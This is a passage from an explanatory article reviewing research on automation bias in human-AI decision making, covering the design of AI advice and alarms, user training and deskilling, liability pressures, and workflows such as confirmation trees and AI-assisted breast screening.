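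Some participants then received advice from an AI that was biased against Black and Muslim men. When the AI recommended calling the police, clinicians and non-clinicians both became more likely to call them for these men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased. With only a flag, participants still had to decide for themselves whether the risk justified calling the police.

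However, a verdict can be better than a probability if people give a good AI too little weight. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, asked 150 loan specialists to approve applicants who would repay on time and refuse the others. Some saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment. Others saw only whether that estimate was above a threshold. With the threshold at 50%, specialists were 4 percentage points more accurate than with the full estimate and 6 points more accurate than without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than with the full estimate. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did not work as well.

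Hiding the exact probability of repayment helped because of how people used it. Specialists earned the same bonus for correctly approving a loan as for correctly refusing one, so they should have approved an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying. But a specialist who undervalues the AI's estimate may see 55% as little better than chance and refuse. If the screen shows only "above 50%", the specialist can't distinguish this applicant from one at 90% and is more likely to approve.

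The two results are compatible. In the loan experiment, the specialists' judgement added nothing to the AI's score, so they did better the more they followed the score. In the hotline experiment, people's own judgement was less biased than the AI, so they did better with a display that left the decision to them. Showing a verdict is therefore a poor choice when the person is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes.

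An AI can also present findings instead of an answer. In the ComplLLM research, Guo and colleagues trained a model to list points in a text that an existing recommendation had missed. Training rewarded it only for points that the text supported and that would improve the best decision someone could make from the recommendation. In a preregistered experiment, 232 people judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic, after seeing one group of annotators' verdict. They were right 49.8% of the time with no further help, 48.2% with another model's direct prediction and 60.9% with the list of points. In theory the direct prediction was the most informative, but people did not benefit from it. (The right answer was the majority view of all annotators, so the list brought people closer to majority opinion.)

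A system can also avoid giving a single verdict by showing two answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a test of this on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on the 46 questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the two answers did no measurable harm, unlike the three options from Sonnet in the tests by Shi and colleagues, but they did not reliably help people correct the AI. On those questions, 61% of people still adopted its suggestion.

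### Explanations that do not expose the fault

An explanation ought to help people notice when an AI is right or wrong for a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, such as one that favoured pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI, and for biased models they could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI.

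| | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased AI, and even that gain could be due to chance. A clinician still has to work out whether a highlighted area is relevant, and may instead find a reason why it could be.

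Guo and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation in the house-price experiment. With the AI that used all six features, people reduced their error by 6.0 points without an explanation and by 5.9 points with a standard one, which showed how many dollars each feature added or subtracted. They reduced it by 6.9 points when the display also highlighted the features where the AI could add something to people's own estimates. With the AI that had less to add, people using the same display reduced their error by only 5.3 points. The researchers had to collect estimates from people working alone before they could produce the highlights. A standard explanation doesn't need this data, but it can't show users which part of the advice is new to them.

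### Where to set the alarm

Many systems calculate a score and raise an alarm if it passes a threshold. Suppose 10 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. With a low threshold, the software flags 9 of the bleeds and 99 healthy scans, so about 8% of its alarms are real. With a high threshold, it flags 6 bleeds and 10 healthy scans, so about 38% are real.

The low threshold flags more bleeds, but readers may stop examining alarms carefully if 11 out of 12 are false. If they confirm only half of the flagged bleeds with the low threshold but 90% with the high one, the alarms lead them to 4.5 and 5.4 bleeds, respectively. But the high threshold leaves four bleeds unflagged instead of one, and a missing flag can make readers less likely to find a bleed themselves. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes eye-tracking research in which readers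 looked less often and for less time at images with cancer when the AI's output was reassuring.

False alarms may do more damage than misses. In *On the independence of compliance and reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students monitor a system with automated help while doing another task. Help prone to false alarms harmed their performance more than help prone to misses. False alarms affected both how people responded to an alarm and how far they trusted its absence, while misses seemed to affect only that trust. Because the participants were students in a simulation, the result doesn't show where a hospital should set its alarm threshold. But a developer who sets the threshold from the AI's accuracy alone leaves out how its errors change people's responses to alarms and their trust in the absence of one.

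### Who can overrule whom

Designers must also decide what happens when the person and the system disagree. Kahn and colleagues compare the two main makers of large passenger aircraft. Airbus sets hard limits, where the software blocks commands that would damage the aircraft or make it lose control. Boeing sets soft limits, which warn pilots but let them go further if they insist. Airbus's approach protects better against pilots' mistakes, and Boeing's protects better against software mistakes.

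Each company has had accidents that exposed weaknesses in its design. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 MAX to prevent stalls, in which the wings lose lift. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS responded to false readings from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Pilots could override MCAS, but that ability is of little use to pilots who don't know what the software is doing. Boeing had not explained it well, and American investigators found that the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Boeing had departed from its own principle of designing for pilots' existing training and experience.

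In June 2009, ice disrupted the speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, over the Atlantic. The autopilot switched off, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. Many alerts came at once, which made the situation hard to understand. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to accept and returned when the pilots lowered the nose, so the right action could seem to cause the problem. Some critics argued that Airbus's protections had left pilots too dependent on automation. If so, a technical choice had contributed to the pilots' errors.

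Kahn and colleagues don't consider either philosophy safer in itself. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and a few accidents couldn't show which philosophy is safer. But in both cases, the crew had to take over from automation at short notice without clearly understanding what it had been doing or why it had stopped.

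## How bias enters through user training and workplace rules

People learn about an AI system from its makers, from their employers, and from seeing what it does. Using it can also weaken the skills they need to check it. Training therefore affects whether people question an AI's advice and whether they are able to. Workplace rules and the law affect what they do when they disagree with it.

### Warnings about error

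*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments, with 175, 198 and 243 participants, in which Vicente and Matute used the same kind of invented tissue samples as in their earlier work on inherited bias. A supposed AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on 10, all of which had the same proportions of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without its advice. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample the AI had got wrong.

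| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
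| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the only reliable difference between groups was that people who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than people who read nothing, and only in the second half of the period with the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude from this experiment that stressing an AI's errors protects people better than stressing its accuracy. The figures are consistent with this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

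The general warning roughly halved errors in the second experiment but made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Once the AI was turned off, the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had it, while the warned group did not. Vicente and Matute count this as a benefit of the warning, but the relevant comparison is between the warned and unwarned groups, and that difference was not significant.

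People followed the AI even though they generally knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of both groups with the AI said they had noticed errors, and those groups estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the people who read nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate best but followed the AI's mistakes most often. Knowing the error rate didn't help them identify which recommendations were wrong. For that they had to examine each sample themselves, which they could do well but often didn't.

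Warnings can also cause underreliance. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. Vicente and Matute's own first experiment showed no such effect. Warned people did just as well as unwarned people on the samples the AI got right, but those samples were easy enough to judge without the AI.

### Lessons in using AI

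A lesson can also aim to make the AI's advice more independent of the user. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) gave 60 people with little chatbot experience two survival scenarios before a lesson and two after it. For each scenario, participants ranked items by importance, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, and submitted a final ranking.

All 60 participants watched a video about AI that also covered sycophancy. A control group of 28 then learned general tips for writing clear prompts. The other 32 learned more about watching for unearned agreement, as well as techniques such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt and asking the AI for criticism and evidence.

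People's first rankings contained an average of 2.2 wrong items, meaning items outside the experts' top six. Each additional wrong item was associated with about 0.26 more wrong items in the AI's advice. This may be partly because some scenarios were harder for both the people and the AI. Final rankings were worse when the advice contained more of the person's own mistakes.

The specific lesson did not significantly reduce the share of users' wrong items that the AI repeated. It did make the AI less likely to give a wrong item the same rank as the user had, with odds about three quarters lower than in the control group (95% confidence interval 27% to 91%). Final rankings did not improve measurably. Because both groups watched the video, the experiment measured only the effect of the extra instruction, not whether a general lesson on AI is useful.

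Wrong AI advice can still mislead doctors who have been trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six written cases with recommendations from a language model. For half of the physicians, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. According to the trial's registry entry, *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, participants were registered in Pakistan and had to have at least ten hours of instruction in using language models, including hands-on practice.

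Physicians who received only correct advice scored about 85%, and those who received some wrong advice scored about 73%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. Both groups had the training and the AI, so the trial measures how much wrong advice lowered trained doctors' scores. It might have lowered untrained doctors' scores more.

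### Learning from a system that rarely fails

People who have seen an AI succeed many times in a row tend to stop checking it, which researchers call complacency. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested whether experiencing failures during training reduces complacency. Their 24 participants operated a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants could look up readings to verify its diagnosis. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked more of the readings afterwards, but still not all the ones they should have.

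Trainees may never see the AI fail during ordinary practice. If an AI is wrong on 2% of cases, a trainee who practises on 50 cases has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes, and needs about 150 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Trainers who want everyone to see mistakes therefore have to add some to the practice cases. They should also tell trainees they have done this, or trainees may think the AI is much worse than it is.

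Drivers often learn about driver-assistance software without any training. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla's president tested Autopilot in the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving the system, in 2016, and wrote about missing exits while absorbed in emails and calls. The driver in that crash had ignored several alerts to keep hands on the wheel. Kahn and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers who started with a capable system carried their trust over to other systems that might be less capable.

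Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used software to find bleeding in the brain. Only 18% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Half said they trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only 3% did when it conflicted with their first impression. If they behave as they say, the software can make them more confident but will almost never lead them to correct a mistake.

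People's general knowledge of AI also affects how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a national-security identification task, with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

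A short introduction to AI could therefore turn mild distrust into overreliance, but only if teaching people about AI has the same effect as the knowledge they already have. The study can't establish this, because people who know a lot about AI also differ from others in education, occupation and much else.

### Losing the ability to check

Regular use of an AI may also make people worse at the task itself. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28% of cases in the three months before its introduction and 22% in the three months after.

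van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, treats this as the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can weaken unaided performance. It may be, but the study is observational. It compares 795 colonoscopies from the first period with 648 different ones from the second, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 including those with the software, so haste or tiredness could explain part of the fall.

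The cause is in doubt because doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in 25% of colonoscopies, below their earlier rate without it. Such software usually raises detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have become less careful, whether or not the software was on. A trial could separate these explanations by randomly giving some doctors the software for several months and then testing all of them without it.

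Even if the fall was real, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to on-screen highlights and searched less carefully without them, a habit they might quickly unlearn. Van Zyl raises a different concern, that trainees may accept an AI's suggestions from the start and never acquire the skill. A before-and-after comparison would not detect this, because their performance would not decline.

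A person who can no longer do the task alone is a poor check on the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor is wrong on 20, with independent errors. They disagree on 26 cases, and the doctor is right in 8 of these. If her accuracy then falls from 80% to 60%, they disagree on 42 cases, and she is right in only 6. A tiebreaker would then have more disputes to settle and could correct fewer of the AI's errors.

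Most teams have no tiebreaker, so when the doctor and the AI disagree, the doctor has to decide whether to keep her own answer. She used to be right in 31% of disagreements and is now right in 14%. If she realises this, she will usually defer to the AI. The AI then makes the team's only real judgement, and the errors in the reports she signs are the AI's errors. She can't avoid this by thinking harder about the case, because she no longer has the skill to judge it.

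### Two missile-defence systems

An organisation's rules can have a similar effect on people who still have the necessary skill. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. With both systems, people can handle identification and firing, or the system can fire automatically unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues compare the two because their technology is very similar but their rules and training differ.

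The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War, so operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical failures and criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a target the system had misidentified. The rules required human approval, but an operator who had seconds to decide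 and was used to trusting the system was unlikely to judge the target independently.

The Navy gives people more of the work. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction.

Despite the Navy's preference for human judgement, the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier.

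The Patriot operators accepted wrong information from the system, while the crew of the *Vincennes* failed to use correct information. Having several people on the task gave little protection, probably because they were all under the same stress and all expected an attack. These accidents can't show which service has the better rules, because there were only a few of them, fifteen years apart, and soldiers defending against ballistic missiles have less time than sailors usually do. The Navy's manual also came out after the *Vincennes* disaster, so its warnings may not describe what that crew had learned.

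### The legal cost of disagreeing

People may follow an AI against their own judgement because they expect to be blamed if they don't. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about a case in which a radiologist missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the patient was seriously harmed.

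In the bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the description mentioned no AI, and 50% did when an AI had also missed the bleed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9% did when the AI had found it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Some extra blame may be fair, because a radiologist who overrides a flag has been warned. How much depends on how often such flags are false. Jurors who learned about the AI's error rates were more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its "normal" results are wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

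The radiologist's workflow also affected blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by the same group, in which 282 people considered the same missed bleed and the AI always flagged the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 people (74.7%) faulted a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the flag, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The experiment can't show whether jurors gave credit for the second reading or for the initial judgement made without the AI.

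These results give radiologists a reason to act on flags they believe are false. An unnecessary follow-up scan takes up the patient's time, worries them, and costs someone money, but the radiologist can be sued over a missed bleed. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel this pressure. When radiologists give in to it, the hospital's records show them agreeing with the AI even though they disagreed.

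The effect extends beyond radiology and American juries. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

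| Dose given and AI's advice | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that rejecting the AI's advice made a doctor look less reasonable when the advice was standard care, but not when it was unusual. A doctor who rejects unusual advice is giving the standard treatment, which counts in the doctor's favour. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose removes this advantage. In that comparison, American adults rated doctors who agreed with the AI about 0.4 points more reasonable, for either dose. The differences among Germans were less consistent, and only some were statistically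 significant.

All of these participants judged short written cases. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, and most malpractice claims settle before trial. But doctors' decisions depend on what they expect a court to do, so even a mistaken fear of liability can make them defer to an AI.

New laws could change these incentives. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association, the largest American physicians' group, wants legislation to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. The association also wants hospitals and others who require the use of a particular product to be held responsible for the harmful errors that result. This would put more of the cost of a bad AI on those who choose it. But if the law protects doctors who follow wrong advice and not those who reject right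 advice, disagreeing with the AI will become relatively riskier than it is now.

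## Workflows that keep human and AI judgements separate

An organisation can stop people from following an AI's wrong advice by hiding the advice from them and using a fixed rule to combine their answers with the AI's. Having people answer before they see the advice only partly prevents this, because they still have to settle each disagreement themselves.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule for combining human and AI judgements. A person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

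Suppose each person is right on a share *H* of cases and the AI on a share *A*, and all errors are independent. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, which has probability *H* × *A*. It also does so if they disagree and the tiebreaker is right:

accuracy of the tree = *HA* + *H* × (chance of disagreement), where the chance of disagreement = *H*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *H*)*A*

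If the people and the AI are all right 80% of the time, the first person and the AI are both right on 64% of cases and disagree on 32%. The tiebreaker settles 80% of those disagreements correctly, so the tree is right on 64% + 25.6% = 89.6% of cases. It needs an average of 1.32 people per case. A majority vote among three people is equally accurate but needs 2.32, even if the third person votes only when the first two disagree. The tree is the same vote with the AI in place of one person, so it is more accurate than the all-human vote if the AI is better than the people and less accurate if the AI is worse.

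Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets about skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. In all six, it was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the three-person vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human answers, but it was less accurate than the AI alone. If errors were independent and people were right 80% of the time, the tree would beat any AI that is right less than 94% of the time. But in these datasets, people and the AI agreed more often than they would have if their answers were independent.

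The AI's threshold for calling a mole malignant controls which errors the tree makes. If the AI called every mole malignant, a mole would count as malignant whenever either doctor said so, but if it called every mole benign, both doctors would have to say "malignant". A clinic that worries most about missed cancers can therefore lower the AI's threshold without retraining its doctors.

### Compared with AI advice

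Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises and one person decides. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopy, news headlines and online reviews. Nobody in these experiments had taken part in a tree, so the researchers simulated one by pairing people who had judged the same case without AI.

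The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). Tiebreaks were needed in 20% of cases when experts judged growths found in colonoscopies, and in 49% of cases when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews.

The difference comes entirely from how each method settles disagreements. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong, and in about 13 the reverse was true. The last column of the table is calculated from these averages.

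| Who settles the disagreement | Correct when the AI is right (21 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (13 cases) | Correct decisions out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% | 17.5 |
| A tiebreaker | 71% | 47% | 21.0 |
| Nobody (the AI's answer stands) | 100% | 0% | 21.0 |

Advised people mostly kept their own answers, whether right or wrong. Tiebreakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI about twice as often. But they rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The advised people's 80% rejection rate is less impressive than it looks because it covers only cases where their own first answer was right.

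On these averages, the tree does better than advised people but no better than the AI alone. It beat the AI in some datasets, mainly those where advised people also beat the AI.

Berger and colleagues found that advised people couldn't tell right advice from wrong and accepted too little of it. Either problem could explain why they did worse than the tree. According to their model, much of the tree's advantage came from people's reluctance to change their minds. If advised people had been no better at telling right advice from wrong but had accepted 87% of opposing advice instead of about 29%, they would have settled about 21.5 of the 34 disagreements correctly, slightly more than the tiebreakers did. But people who accept that much opposing advice are hardly checking the AI.

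### When the tree does worse

The tree works well only when people can do the task without help. On the fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the formula, a tree with these accuracies would be right only about 70% of the time, because a tiebreaker who is almost guessing rejects nearly half of the correct AI answers that reach them. People who saw the AI's verdict along with a statement of its accuracy beat the tree by 6 percentage points. Berger and colleagues made 16 comparisons between the tree and advice that came with explanations or similar information. The tree clearly won 11 and lost three, and all three losses were on these hotel reviews.

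The tree also depends on the AI usually being right. It was right 10.4 percentage points more often than advised people when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. It would therefore give little protection if the AI deteriorated as badly as the one in the heart-sound trial, though a rise in tiebreaks would at least alert the hospital.

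How the tree compares with AI advice depends heavily on who breaks ties. In five of the datasets, the researchers could sort people into thirds by unaided accuracy. With a tiebreaker from the top third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the first person was from the bottom third and by 5.6 points when the first person was from the top third. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third, it did 1 to 3.3 points worse than AI advice. A hospital should therefore send disputed cases to its best doctors, who would see only a minority of all cases.

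Correlated errors also weaken the tree. At the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured, a person and an AI who are each right 80% of the time disagree on only about 19% of cases, and their shared mistakes never reach the tiebreaker. If the tiebreaker settles 59% of disagreements correctly, midway between the measured 71% and 47%, the tree is right 81.7% of the time, compared with 89.6% under independence. Its gain over a single person is then 1.7 percentage points instead of 9.6.

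A real tree might also change how people behave, which simulations built from old answers can't show. People may take less care if they know that an AI will check every answer. A tiebreaker who knows that a case is in dispute may take more care, or may try to guess which answer came from the AI.

### Combining separate answers statistically

The tree doesn't use the person's or the AI's confidence. A statistical rule can, and it doesn't need a tiebreaker. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents one such rule, which later researchers have built on. In the experiment, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven". People chose one category and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. The classifiers gave a probability for every category.

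In the model, a person or classifier has a hidden score for each category, and the correct category tends to score higher. The model uses pictures with known answers to estimate how well each party's scores separate right categories from wrong ones, how the scores relate to stated confidence, and how strongly the two parties' scores correlate. It then calculates the most likely category for a new picture, given both answers.

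The hidden scores of a person and a classifier correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. These are correlations between scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the error correlations in earlier sections. For two equally good judges, the model agrees with Clemen and Winkler's formula, by which a person and a classifier are equivalent to 1.43 independent judges and two people to 1.18.

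A somewhat worse classifier can therefore help a person more than a second person who is just as good as she is. According to the model's formula, with correlations typical of the experiment, this holds if the classifier separates right categories from wrong ones at least 79% as well as she does. When the classifier is better than the person, combining it with her judgements helps more than adding a second, equally good classifier if she does at least 72% as well as it does. Outside this fairly narrow range, two people or two classifiers do better than one of each.

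Confidence ratings helped most when the pictures were hard. On the most distorted ones, the combined judgement was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the chosen categories. Adding both parties' confidence and a correction for the mistakes each tended to make raised this to 74.8%. Confidence was much less useful when Shi and colleagues used it to route questions between people and language models, so an organisation should test it on its own cases. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts the method to language models, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, to indicate uncertainty.

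Medical diagnosis is harder to handle this way because there are thousands of possible answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) devised a simpler rule for the 40,000 diagnoses in the study that the Max Planck Society described. They matched each diagnosis to a code in a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms counted as the same answer. A diagnosis then received 1 point for each list it headed, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place, and so on. They weighted these points according to how accurate the doctors or the particular model had been on other cases.

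Suppose a doctor and two language models have equal weights. The doctor lists pulmonary embolism first, one model lists it second and the other lists it third. That diagnosis gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 points. If each model has a different first choice that nobody else lists, those diagnoses get only 1 point each. Wrong diagnoses rarely get points from several sources because there are many possible wrong ones.

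The five models failed to list the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases. An individual doctor listed it in 30% to 38% of the cases a model had missed, most often in first place. Adding one doctor therefore improved every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average doctor. Adding a doctor to the combination of all five models also improved it.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and a doctor has less to add to a newer model that misses fewer diagnoses. The cases also came from an online platform whose editors may have chosen them for their educational value. Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably the most a clinic could expect.

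### Why no fixed rule is safe

A rule that seems sensible can make a team less accurate than either of its members. Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the chance of illness for 200 patients, who fall into four groups.

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 90 | 40 |

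The doctor's estimates are calibrated: they match how often patients turn out to be ill. Of the 100 patients she gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90 are ill, and of the 100 she gives a 40% chance, 40 are ill. The same is true of the AI. If each calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50%, each judges 150 of the 200 patients correctly.

Averaging their estimates gives 65% for the 20 patients on whom they disagree. The team therefore calls all 20 ill, is wrong every time, and gets only 140 patients right in total. Following whoever is more confident has the same result. Someone who had seen how the two did on the same past patients would know that disagreement here means the patient is healthy, and would get 160 right.

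*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that the problem is general. If a fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer never does worse than the least accurate member of the team, it must in effect always follow the same member. This is because a rule that sometimes sides with each member must go against the doctor at some pair of estimates and against the AI at another, and there could be patients for whom it is wrong both times, as in the example. The theorem also covers majority voting, so the confirmation tree isn't guaranteed to do as well as even the least accurate member.

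The theorem's one exception is that it is safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain. Even 95% certainty is not enough, because estimates that are right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often when the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other overrule only obvious mistakes.

Otherwise a guarantee requires either independent judgements or data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Peng and colleagues favour collecting data, since nobody can generally ensure independence. Independence is also hard to create on demand. Byun and Wilder had limited success with prompts meant to make an AI's errors run opposite to people's. A hospital that wants to know whether a combination rule is safe therefore needs past cases with the doctor's unaided answer, the AI's answer and the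 true diagnosis. It can't collect the unaided answers if its doctors always see the AI's output first.

### Breast screening as a field test

Breast screening is the largest practical test of these workflows. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram. When they disagree about whether to recall the woman for more tests, additional readers decide in a step called arbitration. If an AI replaces one of the radiologists, double reading becomes much like a confirmation tree.

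de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, cite a Swedish study of this arrangement, ScreenTrustCAD. One radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the same idea with old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. They kept the first reader's original decision, replaced the second reader's with that of a Google AI, and asked 22 readers to carry out the arbitration. The results were about as good as with two human readers.

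The AI can also give its opinion after both radiologists have finished. In GEMINI, a Scottish study of 10,889 women by de Vries and colleagues, readers saw the AI's answer only if it recommended a recall and routine double reading had not. This happened for 1,345 women. Readers reviewed these cases, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine reading had already found. Most of these extra checks took less than 30 seconds. This workflow kept the human judgements separate from the AI's until the last step, but it added to the readers' work.

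MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with 105,934 women, did not keep human and AI judgements separate. An AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading, with 44% less reading work. The article describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported screening to have reported results.

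| Study | Role of the AI | Cancers detected, compared with double reading | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaces one reader | 4% more | 4% fewer |
| Warren and colleagues | Replaces one reader | 7.8 against 7.6 per 1,000 | 3.9% against 4.2% |
| GEMINI | Checks after both readers | 10.4% more | 11.3% more |
| MASAI | Sorts cases and marks images | 29% more | No increase in false alarms |

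(The differences in the London study could be due to chance.)

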